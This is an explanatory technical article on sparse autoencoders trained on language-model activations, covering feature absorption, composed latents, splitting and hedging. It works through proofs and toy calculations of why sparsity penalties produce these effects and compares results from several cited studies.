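# Feature absorption and composed latents in sparse autoencoders

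## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what would a conceptually pure latent be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a large set. Researchers hope that each part, called a latent, will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or words that begin with S.

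Feature absorption and composed latents are two ways a latent can fail to be conceptually pure. In absorption, the latent for a general property fails to fire in some cases where the property is present, because a more specific latent fires instead. A composed latent represents several properties at once, even though they can also occur separately. Both matter to anyone who wants to use latents as detectors. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which gave absorption its name, warns that a latent with hidden exceptions is an unreliable way to monitor a model for bias or deceptive behaviour.

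### Activations as sums of features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The obvious way to interpret this vector is one number at a time. In some layers, each number is the output of a single artificial neuron, so one could collect the texts on which a neuron fires and name the neuron after what those texts have in common.

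Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly doesn't work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and knowing that one has fired tells you little about the input.

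A more promising unit is a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature, meaning a property that the network represents, as having a direction of its own. If d1, d2, d3 are the directions and f1, f2, f3 the strengths with which the features are present, the activation vector is their weighted sum:

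h = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

This is a hypothesis about trained networks. A fair amount of evidence supports it, and nearly all work on SAEs assumes it.

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may have use for many more features than that. It can represent them by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This causes interference, where the presence of one feature makes the features it overlaps with look slightly present too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

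Two features can even share a single dimension if one raises its value and the other lowers it, so that h = f1 − f2. When only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which one it is, and the size of h gives its strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

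Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron then takes part in the directions of many features. But Shi and colleagues note that perpendicular feature directions also make neurons polysemantic if they don't line up with the neurons.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE tries to undo the sum. It sees only h and has to find both the directions and the strengths. The first half, the encoder, computes one number for each latent:

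z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is the encoder direction of one latent. The encoder measures how far h points that way, adds a constant from b_enc, and the function ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A latent fires if its number stays above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ.

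The number of latents is the SAE's width. It normally exceeds the dimension of h by a wide margin: Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. With so much room, perfect reconstruction alone would be easy and meaningless. Training therefore minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The bracket in the second is the L1 of the code, the total of all latent activations, and the constant λ sets how much it counts. (Implementations often hold the decoder columns at unit length. Otherwise an SAE could halve every activation, double every column, and lower the penalty without changing anything of substance.)

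Ideally, the penalty would limit L0, the number of latents that fire on an input. L1 is an imperfect substitute that gradient descent can optimize. Two latents at strength 0.5 have the same L1 as one latent at strength 1, but twice the L0. L1 also makes latents fire too weakly. If a feature is present with strength a, and one latent has exactly the right direction and fires with strength z, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, which is below the feature's true strength.

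Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with the TopK variant. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at k. The loss is the squared error alone. They scaled the method to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

A preference for few active latents should lead to the network's own features, according to an argument from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with reconstructing signals from few measurements. Recovering thousands of strengths from a vector of 512 numbers is generally impossible, because infinitely many combinations fit. If only a handful of the strengths are above zero, far fewer combinations fit, and under suitable conditions only one does.

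*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a strong version of this. Suppose at most K features are active at a time, their directions are sufficiently distinct, and the features occur in every combination. Then any smaller set of directions that still describes all the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions at once for some activations.

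A small experiment by Chanin and colleagues also supports this. They made artificial activations from four perpendicular feature directions, let the features fire independently, and trained an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features.

There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn directions that meet the conditions for a unique answer, and suggests that their one-step encoder may be too simple to find that answer anyway. Sparsity also stops being informative at the extreme. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, but would reveal no structure. The condition about combinations matters most here, because real features don't appear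 in every combination.

### Two tests of purity

A latent is conceptually pure if it passes two tests. The encoder test is that it fires exactly when one particular feature is present. The decoder test is that it writes only that feature's direction into the reconstruction. A decomposition made up entirely of such latents is concept-aligned.

Peng and colleagues use graded versions of both. Their "direction recovery" requires the decoder direction to be close to the feature's direction. "Activation recovery" requires a high F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

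A latent's decoder direction can closely match a feature even if the latent never fires when that feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features, each of which had a closely matching decoder direction in the SAE. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, as many as 17 never did.

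The encoder test requires a latent to fire on all instances of its concept and only on those, and "only" is much easier to check than "all". Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly, so the latent does very well on "only". But in a random sample of text it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places.

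A simpler example made such gaps a research topic. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, and it fires on most of them, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained with labels) correctly detects the initial S from the same activation.

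Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead. Its decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as that of 6510. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the reconstruction still receives roughly the usual amount of "starts with S".

Checking whether a latent is pure requires looking at both its decoder and its firing pattern. Latent 6510 would seem pure from its decoder, which writes the right direction, but it doesn't fire in one case where it should. Latent 1085 fires on the right word, but its decoder writes a second feature's direction along with its own.

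Ordinary inspection tends to miss this because people usually name a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, and those texts can't show the cases it skips. Gao and colleagues give an example from earlier work on automatic explanations, in which a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that it fires on every "stop" still gets a high score.

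High interpretability scores don't show that a latent passes the decoder test either. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or constrained them to stay close to those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### How two features can occur together

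Whether an SAE finds pure latents for two features depends heavily on how often the features appear with and without each other. Four probabilities, which add up to 1, describe this completely: the probability that both features appear, that only the first appears, that only the second appears, and that neither appears.

| | Feature 2 present | Feature 2 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 present | p11 | p10 |
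| Feature 1 absent | p01 | p00 |

If the features are independent, p11 is the product of their separate frequencies. The toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues succeeded in this setting.

If feature 2 never occurs without feature 1 (p01 = 0), feature 1 is the parent and feature 2 is the child. For example, "starts with S" is the parent of "short", because the word "short" always starts with S, as do many other words.

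If neither feature occurs without the other, p10 and p01 are both zero. The rows below illustrate the three cases. The first two use the toy model's frequencies, 25% for one feature and 5% for the other, and the last uses 5% for both.

| Case | p11 | p10 | p01 | p00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0125 | 0.2375 | 0.0375 | 0.7125 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always together | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

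If both features always appear at strength 1, the activations contain only the sum d1 + d2, and any other two vectors with the same sum would fit equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always co-occur. One may reasonably doubt whether they are two features at all. A latent that merges them isn't composed in the sense used here, because composition requires features that can occur apart.

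Most real pairs fall somewhere between the rows, with p10 and p01 above zero but p11 larger than chance would make it.

The parent-child relation between features need not hold between their latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in trained SAEs no absorbing latent was a strict child of the parent's latent, and concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. This is not very surprising, because an absorbing latent by definition fires on tokens where the parent's latent does not, so the tokens it fires on could hardly be a subset of the parent latent's.

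### Absorption, composition, splitting and hedging

Four terms for impure or unstable latents are easy to mix up:

- Absorption: a parent's latent stays silent on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries the parent's direction there.
- Composition: one latent stands for a combination of features that can also occur apart, like Peng and colleagues' invented word "sidewalktree" for someone who usually sees the two together.
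- Splitting: several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one latent of a narrower SAE.
- Hedging: an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent because this lowers the reconstruction error.

Splitting is the oldest of the four. Bricken and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, after training SAEs of increasing width on the same network. They found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in the SAE with 512 latents, three in the one with 4,096, and many more in the one with 16,384. They interpreted this as a gain in resolution, which it often is. For example, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l, a split that would not mislead anyone. They regard absorption as the harmful variety of splitting, in which the general latent seems intact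 but has arbitrary exceptions.

Splitting may not be permanent. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that some general latents deteriorated as width grew, then recovered at the largest widths.

Hedging can look like absorption, since both put a second feature's direction into a latent's decoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, separate the two by cause. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity when both features have their own latents, and it gets worse as the SAE gets wider. When one of the features has no latent, reconstruction error causes hedging, which gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Shrinking an SAE until absorption disappears therefore tends to introduce hedging. In their simplest experiment, an SAE with a single latent was trained on a parent feature that occurred with its child a fifth of the time. The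 latent's encoder and decoder both ended up with about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's.

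## Why does a sparsity penalty make a general latent skip its exceptions?

Absorption can appear even when the parent and child features each have their own latent and the reconstruction is perfect, because the loss also penalizes how strongly the latents fire. Hedging, by contrast, goes away once an SAE has a latent for every feature.

Without absorption, an SAE activates two latents on the token "short", one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But "short" always starts with S, so the "short" latent's decoder could write both directions. The "starts with S" latent could then stay inactive on this token, and the SAE would reconstruct the same activation with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues formalize this argument in a short proof and test it on SAEs trained on artificial data.

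### The proof

The parent's direction is d1 and the child's is d2 (f1 and f2 in the paper). The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Since the child never occurs alone, only three inputs are possible: d1 with probability p10, d1 + d2 with probability p11, and 0 with probability p00.

The proof compares a family of SAEs. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

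| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | d1 − δ·d2 | d1 |
| Child's latent | d2 | d2 + δ·d1 |

Neither latent shows absorption at δ = 0, and absorption is complete at δ = 1. The encoder of the parent's latent creates the exceptions because its negative component along d2 lowers the activation exactly when the child is present.

The encoder has no bias terms, so a latent's activation is the dot product of the input with its encoder direction, or zero if that is negative. The results for the three inputs are as follows.

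- If h = d1, the parent's latent fires at 1 and the child's at 0. The reconstruction is d1.
- If h = d1 + d2, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)·d1 + (d2 + δ·d1), which equals d1 + d2.
- If h = 0, neither latent fires and the reconstruction is 0.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. In the second case, whatever the parent's latent stops writing, the child's latent writes instead.

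That leaves the sparsity term. The L1 is 1 when the parent occurs alone, 2 − δ when both features occur, and 0 otherwise, so on average it is

L1 cost = p11(2 − δ) + p10

This penalty falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the two features sometimes occur together. With the toy model's frequencies of 25% for the parent and 5% for the child, p11 is 0.05 and p10 is 0.20. The penalty is then 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 for the clean SAE and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 for the fully absorbed one.

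The reconstruction error is zero everywhere in the family, so any positive penalty weight λ favours absorption.

The proof considers only one family of weights, but that is enough to show that the clean SAE is not even a local minimum of the loss, because the family starts at the clean SAE and the loss falls immediately from there. The proof doesn't show that the SAE at δ = 1 is the best possible, since SAEs outside the family might have a lower loss. Chanin and colleagues therefore assume that the SAE learns weights of this form when they claim that gradient descent will favour absorption.

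### Does the saving come from a longer decoder?

In the proof, the absorbing decoder direction, d2 + δ·d1, has length √(1 + δ²), which is about 1.41 at full absorption. An SAE can lower its L1 by using longer decoder directions, so some implementations fix the length at 1. Perhaps the lower L1 in the proof comes only from the longer direction.

A short calculation shows that it doesn't. Suppose the absorbing decoder direction must have length 1. To write the same vector as before, the child's latent now has to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1. The average cost becomes

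L1 cost = p10 + p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

The penalty's slope with respect to δ is −p11(1 − δ/√(1 + δ²)). The fraction is always below 1, so the slope is negative and the penalty still falls all the way to δ = 1.

| δ | Cost with the proof's decoder | Cost with a unit-length decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

About two fifths of the saving in the original proof came from the longer decoder, and the rest is a real saving. At δ = 0 the two slopes are identical, so the clean SAE is not a minimum in either version.

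Some SAEs don't constrain the lengths of their decoder directions and penalise each activation multiplied by the length of its direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this gives the same optimal solutions, up to rescaling, as constraining those lengths, so the corrected calculation also applies to these SAEs.

Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty when decoder vectors have unit length. The L1 of a perfect reconstruction is then the length of a path from 0 to h, with one straight segment for each active latent. With two clean latents, the path to d1 + d2 follows two sides of a square and has length 2, while with an absorbing latent it follows the diagonal and has length 1.41.

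The features needn't be perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between d1 and d2 is c, the diagonal has length √(2 + 2c). At c = 0.5, for example, the length is 1.73. As the directions get closer, the length approaches 2 and the saving shrinks, but the saving is zero only when the directions are identical.

The remaining assumptions matter more because absorption adds some reconstruction error when they fail. Real features vary in strength, and a child may sometimes occur without its parent.

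### A trained SAE with one parent and one child

The proof concerns weights that somebody wrote down. Whether training finds them is a separate question, and the toy experiments address it.

Chanin and colleagues start from the setting in which an SAE with four latents recovered four independent features, one firing on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The activations have 50 dimensions, and every feature fires at strength 1. They train the SAE on 100 million of these activations with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003. They then change the data so that one of the three rare features fires only when the common feature does, but still on 5% of all inputs.

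The result is the pattern in the proof at δ = 1. The parent latent's decoder matches the parent's direction perfectly, but the latent fires only when the parent is present and the child is not. The child's latent fires whenever the child is present, and its decoder adds both the parent's and the child's directions to the reconstruction.

The SAE still represents the other two rare features perfectly. They are a useful control because they are exactly as rare as the child and are learned by the same SAE. The child differs from them in that it occurs only with its parent. The experiment also rules out some explanations that might be given for this failure in SAEs trained on language models, because it has no superposition, as many latents as features, and plentiful training data.

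The trained weights also show that absorption needs the encoder and decoder to differ. The encoder of the parent's latent has a negative component along the child's direction, while its decoder has none. One proposed remedy therefore forces each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same.

### Why some latents weaken instead of falling silent

If the parent feature's strength varies relative to the child's, full absorption no longer reconstructs everything. A single latent can scale its decoder direction up or down, but the proportions of the features in it stay fixed, so it can't represent changes in the strength of "starts with S" relative to "short".

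Chanin and colleagues test this by giving the parent's strength a spread of 0.1 around its usual value of 1, and leaving the child's strength fixed. These are some of the activations they report:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

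In this case, called partial absorption, the parent's latent fires at full strength when the parent occurs alone. When the child is also present, it fires at about a fifth of that strength, or not at all if the parent is somewhat weaker than usual. The proposed explanation is that the child's latent supplies most of the parent's direction and the parent's latent adds a small correction.

The unit-length calculation reproduces these numbers closely. With δ = 0.78, the child's latent should fire at √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27, which supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's latent has to make up the difference, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At a strength of 0.75, the difference is −0.03. A latent can't fire negatively, so the parent's latent stays at zero and the reconstruction contains slightly too much of the parent.

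This asymmetry also explains why δ is less than 1. The parent's latent can add to what the child's latent writes but can't subtract from it. If the child's latent supplied the full 1.00, the reconstruction would overshoot whenever the parent was weaker than average, which is about half the time. Supplying 0.78 keeps most of the reduction in L1 and rarely overshoots. There should be less absorption if the parent's strength varied more widely, because the amount that is nearly always present would be smaller.

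If someone uses the parent's latent as a detector, the rows it misses depend on the threshold. With a threshold of zero, it is correct on the second and third rows but misses the fourth, although the parent is only a little weaker there. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses all three rows with the child.

### When the child sometimes occurs alone

The proof also requires that the child never occur without its parent. Few relations between concepts are that strict, so it matters how quickly absorption weakens as the child occurs more often without its parent.

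In another run, the child fires together with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. All strengths are back at exactly 1. The reported activations are:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Absorption is weaker than before, but the parent's latent still loses a third of its strength when the child is present. A unit-length decoder with δ = 0.33 also fits these numbers. It predicts a strength of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 for the parent's latent and √(1 + 0.33²) = 1.05 for the child's.

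The drawback appears in the last row, where the child occurs without the parent. The child's latent still writes some of the parent's direction, because that direction is part of its decoder. Its best activation is 0.95, which leaves a squared error of about 0.10, a tenth of the squared length of the input.

Adding this error to the proof shows what sets the balance. Let p01 be the probability that the child occurs alone. With the proof's original weights, the reconstruction in that case is d2 + δ·d1, so the squared error is δ². The part of the loss that depends on δ is then

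p01·δ² − λ·p11·δ

which is smallest at δ = λ·p11/(2·p01), or at δ = 1 if that number exceeds 1. Unlike in the strict hierarchy, the weight of the penalty now matters, with a heavier penalty producing more absorption. The clean SAE is still not a minimum, however, because the best δ is above zero for any positive λ. The saving grows in proportion to δ and the error only with its square, so a little absorption always pays.

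The formula gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. When the two features occur together 19 times as often as the child occurs alone, it gives δ = 9.5λ. With λ = 0.00003, the coefficient from the main toy experiment, δ would be about 0.0003, but in the trained SAE it is 0.33. Perhaps this run used a heavier penalty, or training had not reached the minimum. Either way, the formula is not a reliable way to predict how much absorption a real SAE will have.

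### Absorption without an L1 penalty

Every calculation so far has used L1, so these results don't show whether absorption is a side effect of L1, as the weakened activations are, or also occurs in TopK SAEs.

Penalizing the number of active latents (L0) instead of L1 still rewards full absorption. In the family of SAEs from the proof, the average L0 for the two features is 0.30 for the clean SAE and 0.25 for the fully absorbed one, the same values as for L1. The two penalties differ for partial absorption. L1 falls gradually as δ increases, while L0 stays at 0.30 until δ reaches 1, because a latent that fires at 0.1 counts as active just like one that fires at 1.

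Penalties between L0 and L1 behave similarly. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the SAE's activations, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. With unit-length decoders, the penalty on an input with both features is (1 − δ)^p + (1 + δ²)^(p/2), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 2^(p/2) at δ = 1. The drop is largest for small p, where the penalty is closest to a count of active latents.

Chanin and colleagues check this case with batch TopK, which limits the average number of active latents per input to k across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. The loss contains no L1 term. The toy model now has 12 perpendicular features. Ten fire independently, each on 15% of inputs. The other two are the parent, which fires on 40% of inputs, and the child, which fires on 60% of the inputs where the parent does. With k = 2, the SAE learns a clear absorption pattern for the parent and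 child.

The frequencies explain why. On average, 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 features are present. A clean SAE would need 2.14 active latents per input, which is more than the budget of 2, so it would have to leave some features out of the reconstruction. Full absorption saves one latent whenever the child is present, which brings the average down to 1.90 and inside the budget. (A caption in the paper gives k = 12, but with that budget every latent could fire on every input, and there would be no pressure at all.)

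The experiment therefore shows that absorption doesn't require L1, but not that every TopK SAE has it, because the k used here falls in the narrow range that is large enough for the absorbed SAE but too small for the clean one. With k = 3, the clean SAE would have more than enough active latents, at least on average. On real activations, a larger k may not remove the pressure toward absorption, since an SAE that uses one fewer latent in one place can usually use another to reduce the error elsewhere.

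Partial absorption does not lower L0, so it is less obvious how gradient descent reaches full absorption. One plausible route is through TopK selection, which drops the weakest activations first. A parent's latent that has weakened slightly is the weakest on any input that contains the child. Once TopK starts to drop it on those inputs, the child's latent can reduce the error by writing more of the parent's direction.

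### A different result under the same name

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also studies absorption under an L0 penalty and derives an exact threshold for it. That threshold is for a different question, and it is easy to misapply.

They consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Each child's direction is the shared family direction plus a part of its own, of length α and perpendicular to everything else. Suppose k children are present at once. An SAE with a latent for each child reconstructs the activation exactly at a cost of λk. An SAE with a single latent for the family pays only λ for sparsity, but it loses every child's own part, for a squared error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when

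λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four.

In this result, the general latent replaces the specific ones. This differs from the absorption described by Chanin and colleagues, where a specific latent fires and the general one doesn't. Replacing the specific latents discards information, so it happens only if the sparsity penalty is large enough to outweigh the reconstruction error. Absorption adds no reconstruction error, so it happens at any penalty. The formula also doesn't apply to the token "short", where only one child is present, because the denominator is zero when k = 1 and the single family latent never gives a lower loss.

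The evidence for the threshold is also somewhat weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues find that it predicts the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings they tried, but that test compares the two losses directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. With trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two notions, but they attribute the kind with exceptions to the dynamics of L1 training. The batch TopK experiment is evidence against that explanation.

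### Is absorption an optimum or a trap?

The proof does not rule out that some unusual choice of directions could make a clean parent and child stable. Dorrell closes much of this gap by deriving a condition that any locally optimal solution must meet in an idealised SAE, whose activations are not limited to what an encoder can compute.

For two latents, A and B, the condition concerns B's activations on all inputs where A is off. We subtract B's overall average from each activation and rescale so that "off" becomes −1. The negative cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these rescaled values. Roughly, B has to vary enough while A is off.

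If we apply this to clean latents for "dog" and "labrador", the only value in the range is −1, because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off. The cosine would have to be exactly 1, so the two latents would pass only if they had the same direction, however rare labradors are.

After absorption, the same test is easy to pass. The general latent now means "dog, but not labrador", so the two latents never fire together. With the toy model's frequencies, the child's latent ranges from −1 to 19 while the parent's latent is off. The two decoder directions are 45 degrees apart, so the required value is −0.71, which is inside that range. Dorrell concludes that absorption is a kind of splitting, in which the general latent becomes another specific category that covers whatever the other categories leave out.

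Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT2-small, an OpenAI language model. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among about 3,700 latents violated it on text like the training data. Some pairs violated it on code and on French and German Wikipedia, so the condition doesn't hold automatically. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired on every token where a certain grammatical latent fired.

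This fits the earlier finding that no absorbing latent is a strict child of the parent's latent. The finding is at best indirect evidence of absorption, because an SAE would also lack parent-child pairs if the language model had no such features. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so a solution that meets it may still not be optimal.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They look for partial minima, solutions that can't be improved by changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone. Training can get stuck at one even if much better solutions exist.

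Their example is a latent for dogs that responds to four breeds. They prove that if an SAE can have one latent for each such group of breeds, it can also have a version in which one breed, say the border collie, has its own latent and the "dog" latent responds only to the other three. They also prove that patterns of this sort, where each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features, always have a partial minimum with a loss above zero.

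The two accounts lead to different predictions about better training. If absorption is a poor solution that an SAE gets stuck in, methods that help it escape such solutions should reduce absorption, but if absorption is the optimum, the same methods should leave it in place or make it worse. Tang and colleagues show that restarting unused latents lowers the loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, but we can't tell from a lower loss whether absorption went down.

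For a parent with its own direction, the calculation favours explaining absorption as the optimum of the loss rather than as a trap in training. The absorbed SAE reconstructs the toy activations perfectly and has a lower total loss than the clean one, so training has no better solution nearby to move to. Tang and colleagues conclude that absorption is a trap, partly because they approximate the loss using inputs with one feature at a time. That approximation is reasonable if features rarely occur together, but a child feature always occurs with its parent. Traps may well add to absorption in real SAEs, but removing them would still leave the incentive that the proof describes.

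## When does a sparsity penalty merge properties that often occur together?

Absorption doesn't require extra latents. A child property never occurs without its parent, so an SAE only has to cover "parent alone" and "parent with child", and two latents can do that. In most pairs of properties, though, each can occur without the other. Red and circle, for example, can occur as red alone, circle alone, or both. To represent each case with one active latent, an SAE needs a third latent for red circles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the SAE could use the latent for.

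### Parts or combinations

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares two ways of representing coloured shapes, an example borrowed from Thorpe (1989). A local code has one neuron for every combination of shape and colour, while a compositional code has one neuron for each shape and one for each colour. With 3 shapes and 5 colours, the local code needs 15 neurons and activates one for each object, while the compositional code needs 8 and activates two.

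The main advantage of composition is that the number of parts grows slowly. Ten properties, each with five possible values, give 50 parts but almost 10 million combinations, and only the list of parts is short enough for a person to read.

However, the local code lets a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No weighted sum of separate shape and colour neurons can do this. Olah also points out that a linear probe could read "red" from the local code, even though that code has no feature for red, so we can't tell from a successful probe which of the two codes a network uses.

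### Why L1 favours combinations

An SAE faces the same choice with its latents, and L1 favours the local code. Suppose the decoder directions w1, w2, w3 have length 1 and the reconstruction is exact. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so

‖h‖ = ‖z1·w1 + z2·w2 + …‖ ≤ z1 + z2 + …

If an SAE reconstructs an activation h exactly and its decoder directions have unit length, the L1 norm of its latent activations is at least the length of h. The two are equal only if every active latent points in the same direction as h. The SAE with the lowest L1 would therefore have a latent for every direction in which activations occur.

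For coloured shapes, those directions are the 15 combinations. If the features are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the two codes compare as follows:

| | Latents needed | L0 per object | L1 per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Composed latents | 15 | 1 | 1.41 |

The bound doesn't depend on which features the network uses, or on whether shape and colour are correlated. With 15 latents available, composed latents have the lower loss even if every shape is equally common in every colour.

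Separate latents give a lower loss than composed ones only because width is limited. With λ = 0.1 and all 15 combinations equally common, eight separate latents give a loss of 0.195 per object, including the small error that L1 causes by making latents fire too weakly. A composed latent gives a loss of only 0.139 on the combination it covers, but eight of them leave seven combinations uncovered. The other latents reconstruct those badly, because any latent with the right shape also adds a wrong colour. The squared error is at least 0.53 for each uncovered combination, which raises the average loss to at least 0.32.

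### What else could the latent be used for?

*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argues that composed latents can leave rare features without a latent. In Till's example, an SAE has three latents for three features, A, B and C. A and B are common and often occur together, while C is rare. Ideally, the SAE would learn one latent for each feature. It may instead learn "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B", leaving no latent for C.

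A one-layer encoder can compute latents for "A without B" and "A and B" if every feature has strength 1 when present. If a and b are the strengths of A and B, the encoder can compute a − b for "A without B" and a + b − 1 for "A and B". After the ReLU, a − b is positive only when A occurs alone, and a + b − 1 is positive only when both occur.

Till doesn't calculate how rare C has to be, but we can calculate it from the loss in the earlier sections. Suppose the features are perpendicular, and latents for A alone and B alone already exist. The question is whether the third latent should go to "A and B" or to C.

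- When A and B both occur, separate latents cost 2λ − λ²/2. A composed latent costs √2·λ − λ²/4. It therefore saves λ(2 − √2) − λ²/4.
- When C occurs, the SAE pays a squared error of 1 if it has no latent for C, and λ − λ²/4 if it has one. The latent for C therefore saves (1 − λ/2)².

With λ = 0.1, a merged latent for A and B reduces the loss by 0.056 each time they occur together, while a latent for C reduces it by 0.90 each time C occurs, about 16 times as much. The merged latent therefore replaces the latent for C if A and B occur together more than about 16 times as often as C. If A and B occur together on 2% of inputs, the merged latent replaces the latent for any feature that occurs on fewer than about 1 in 800 inputs.

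| λ | Saved when A and B both occur | Saved when C occurs | C loses its latent if rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.90 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 0.72 | 1 in 240 |

For comparison, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, or about 1 in 770. At that frequency, it would barely keep its latent in the middle row.

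An L0 penalty favors composition more strongly, since combining two latents of strength 1 reduces the penalty by a full λ. At λ = 0.1, the threshold moves from 1 in 800 to 1 in 450. A hard limit on the number of active latents can also cause mixing, but in a different way. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs whose L0 is too low mix correlated features, which improves their reconstruction.

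The table suggests lowering λ, but Till doubts that this works, because a weaker penalty also does less to stop the SAE from representing features by arbitrary directions. He suspects there may be no value of λ that avoids both problems. The calculation doesn't show whether he is right, but it does show that composition keeps some advantage at any practical penalty.

### Would more latents help?

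The other fix is to make the SAE wider. A fourth latent would solve the example by letting the SAE represent C as well as "A and B". But Till argues that A and B may occur in varying proportions, and the SAE could use the extra latent for another mixture of the two.

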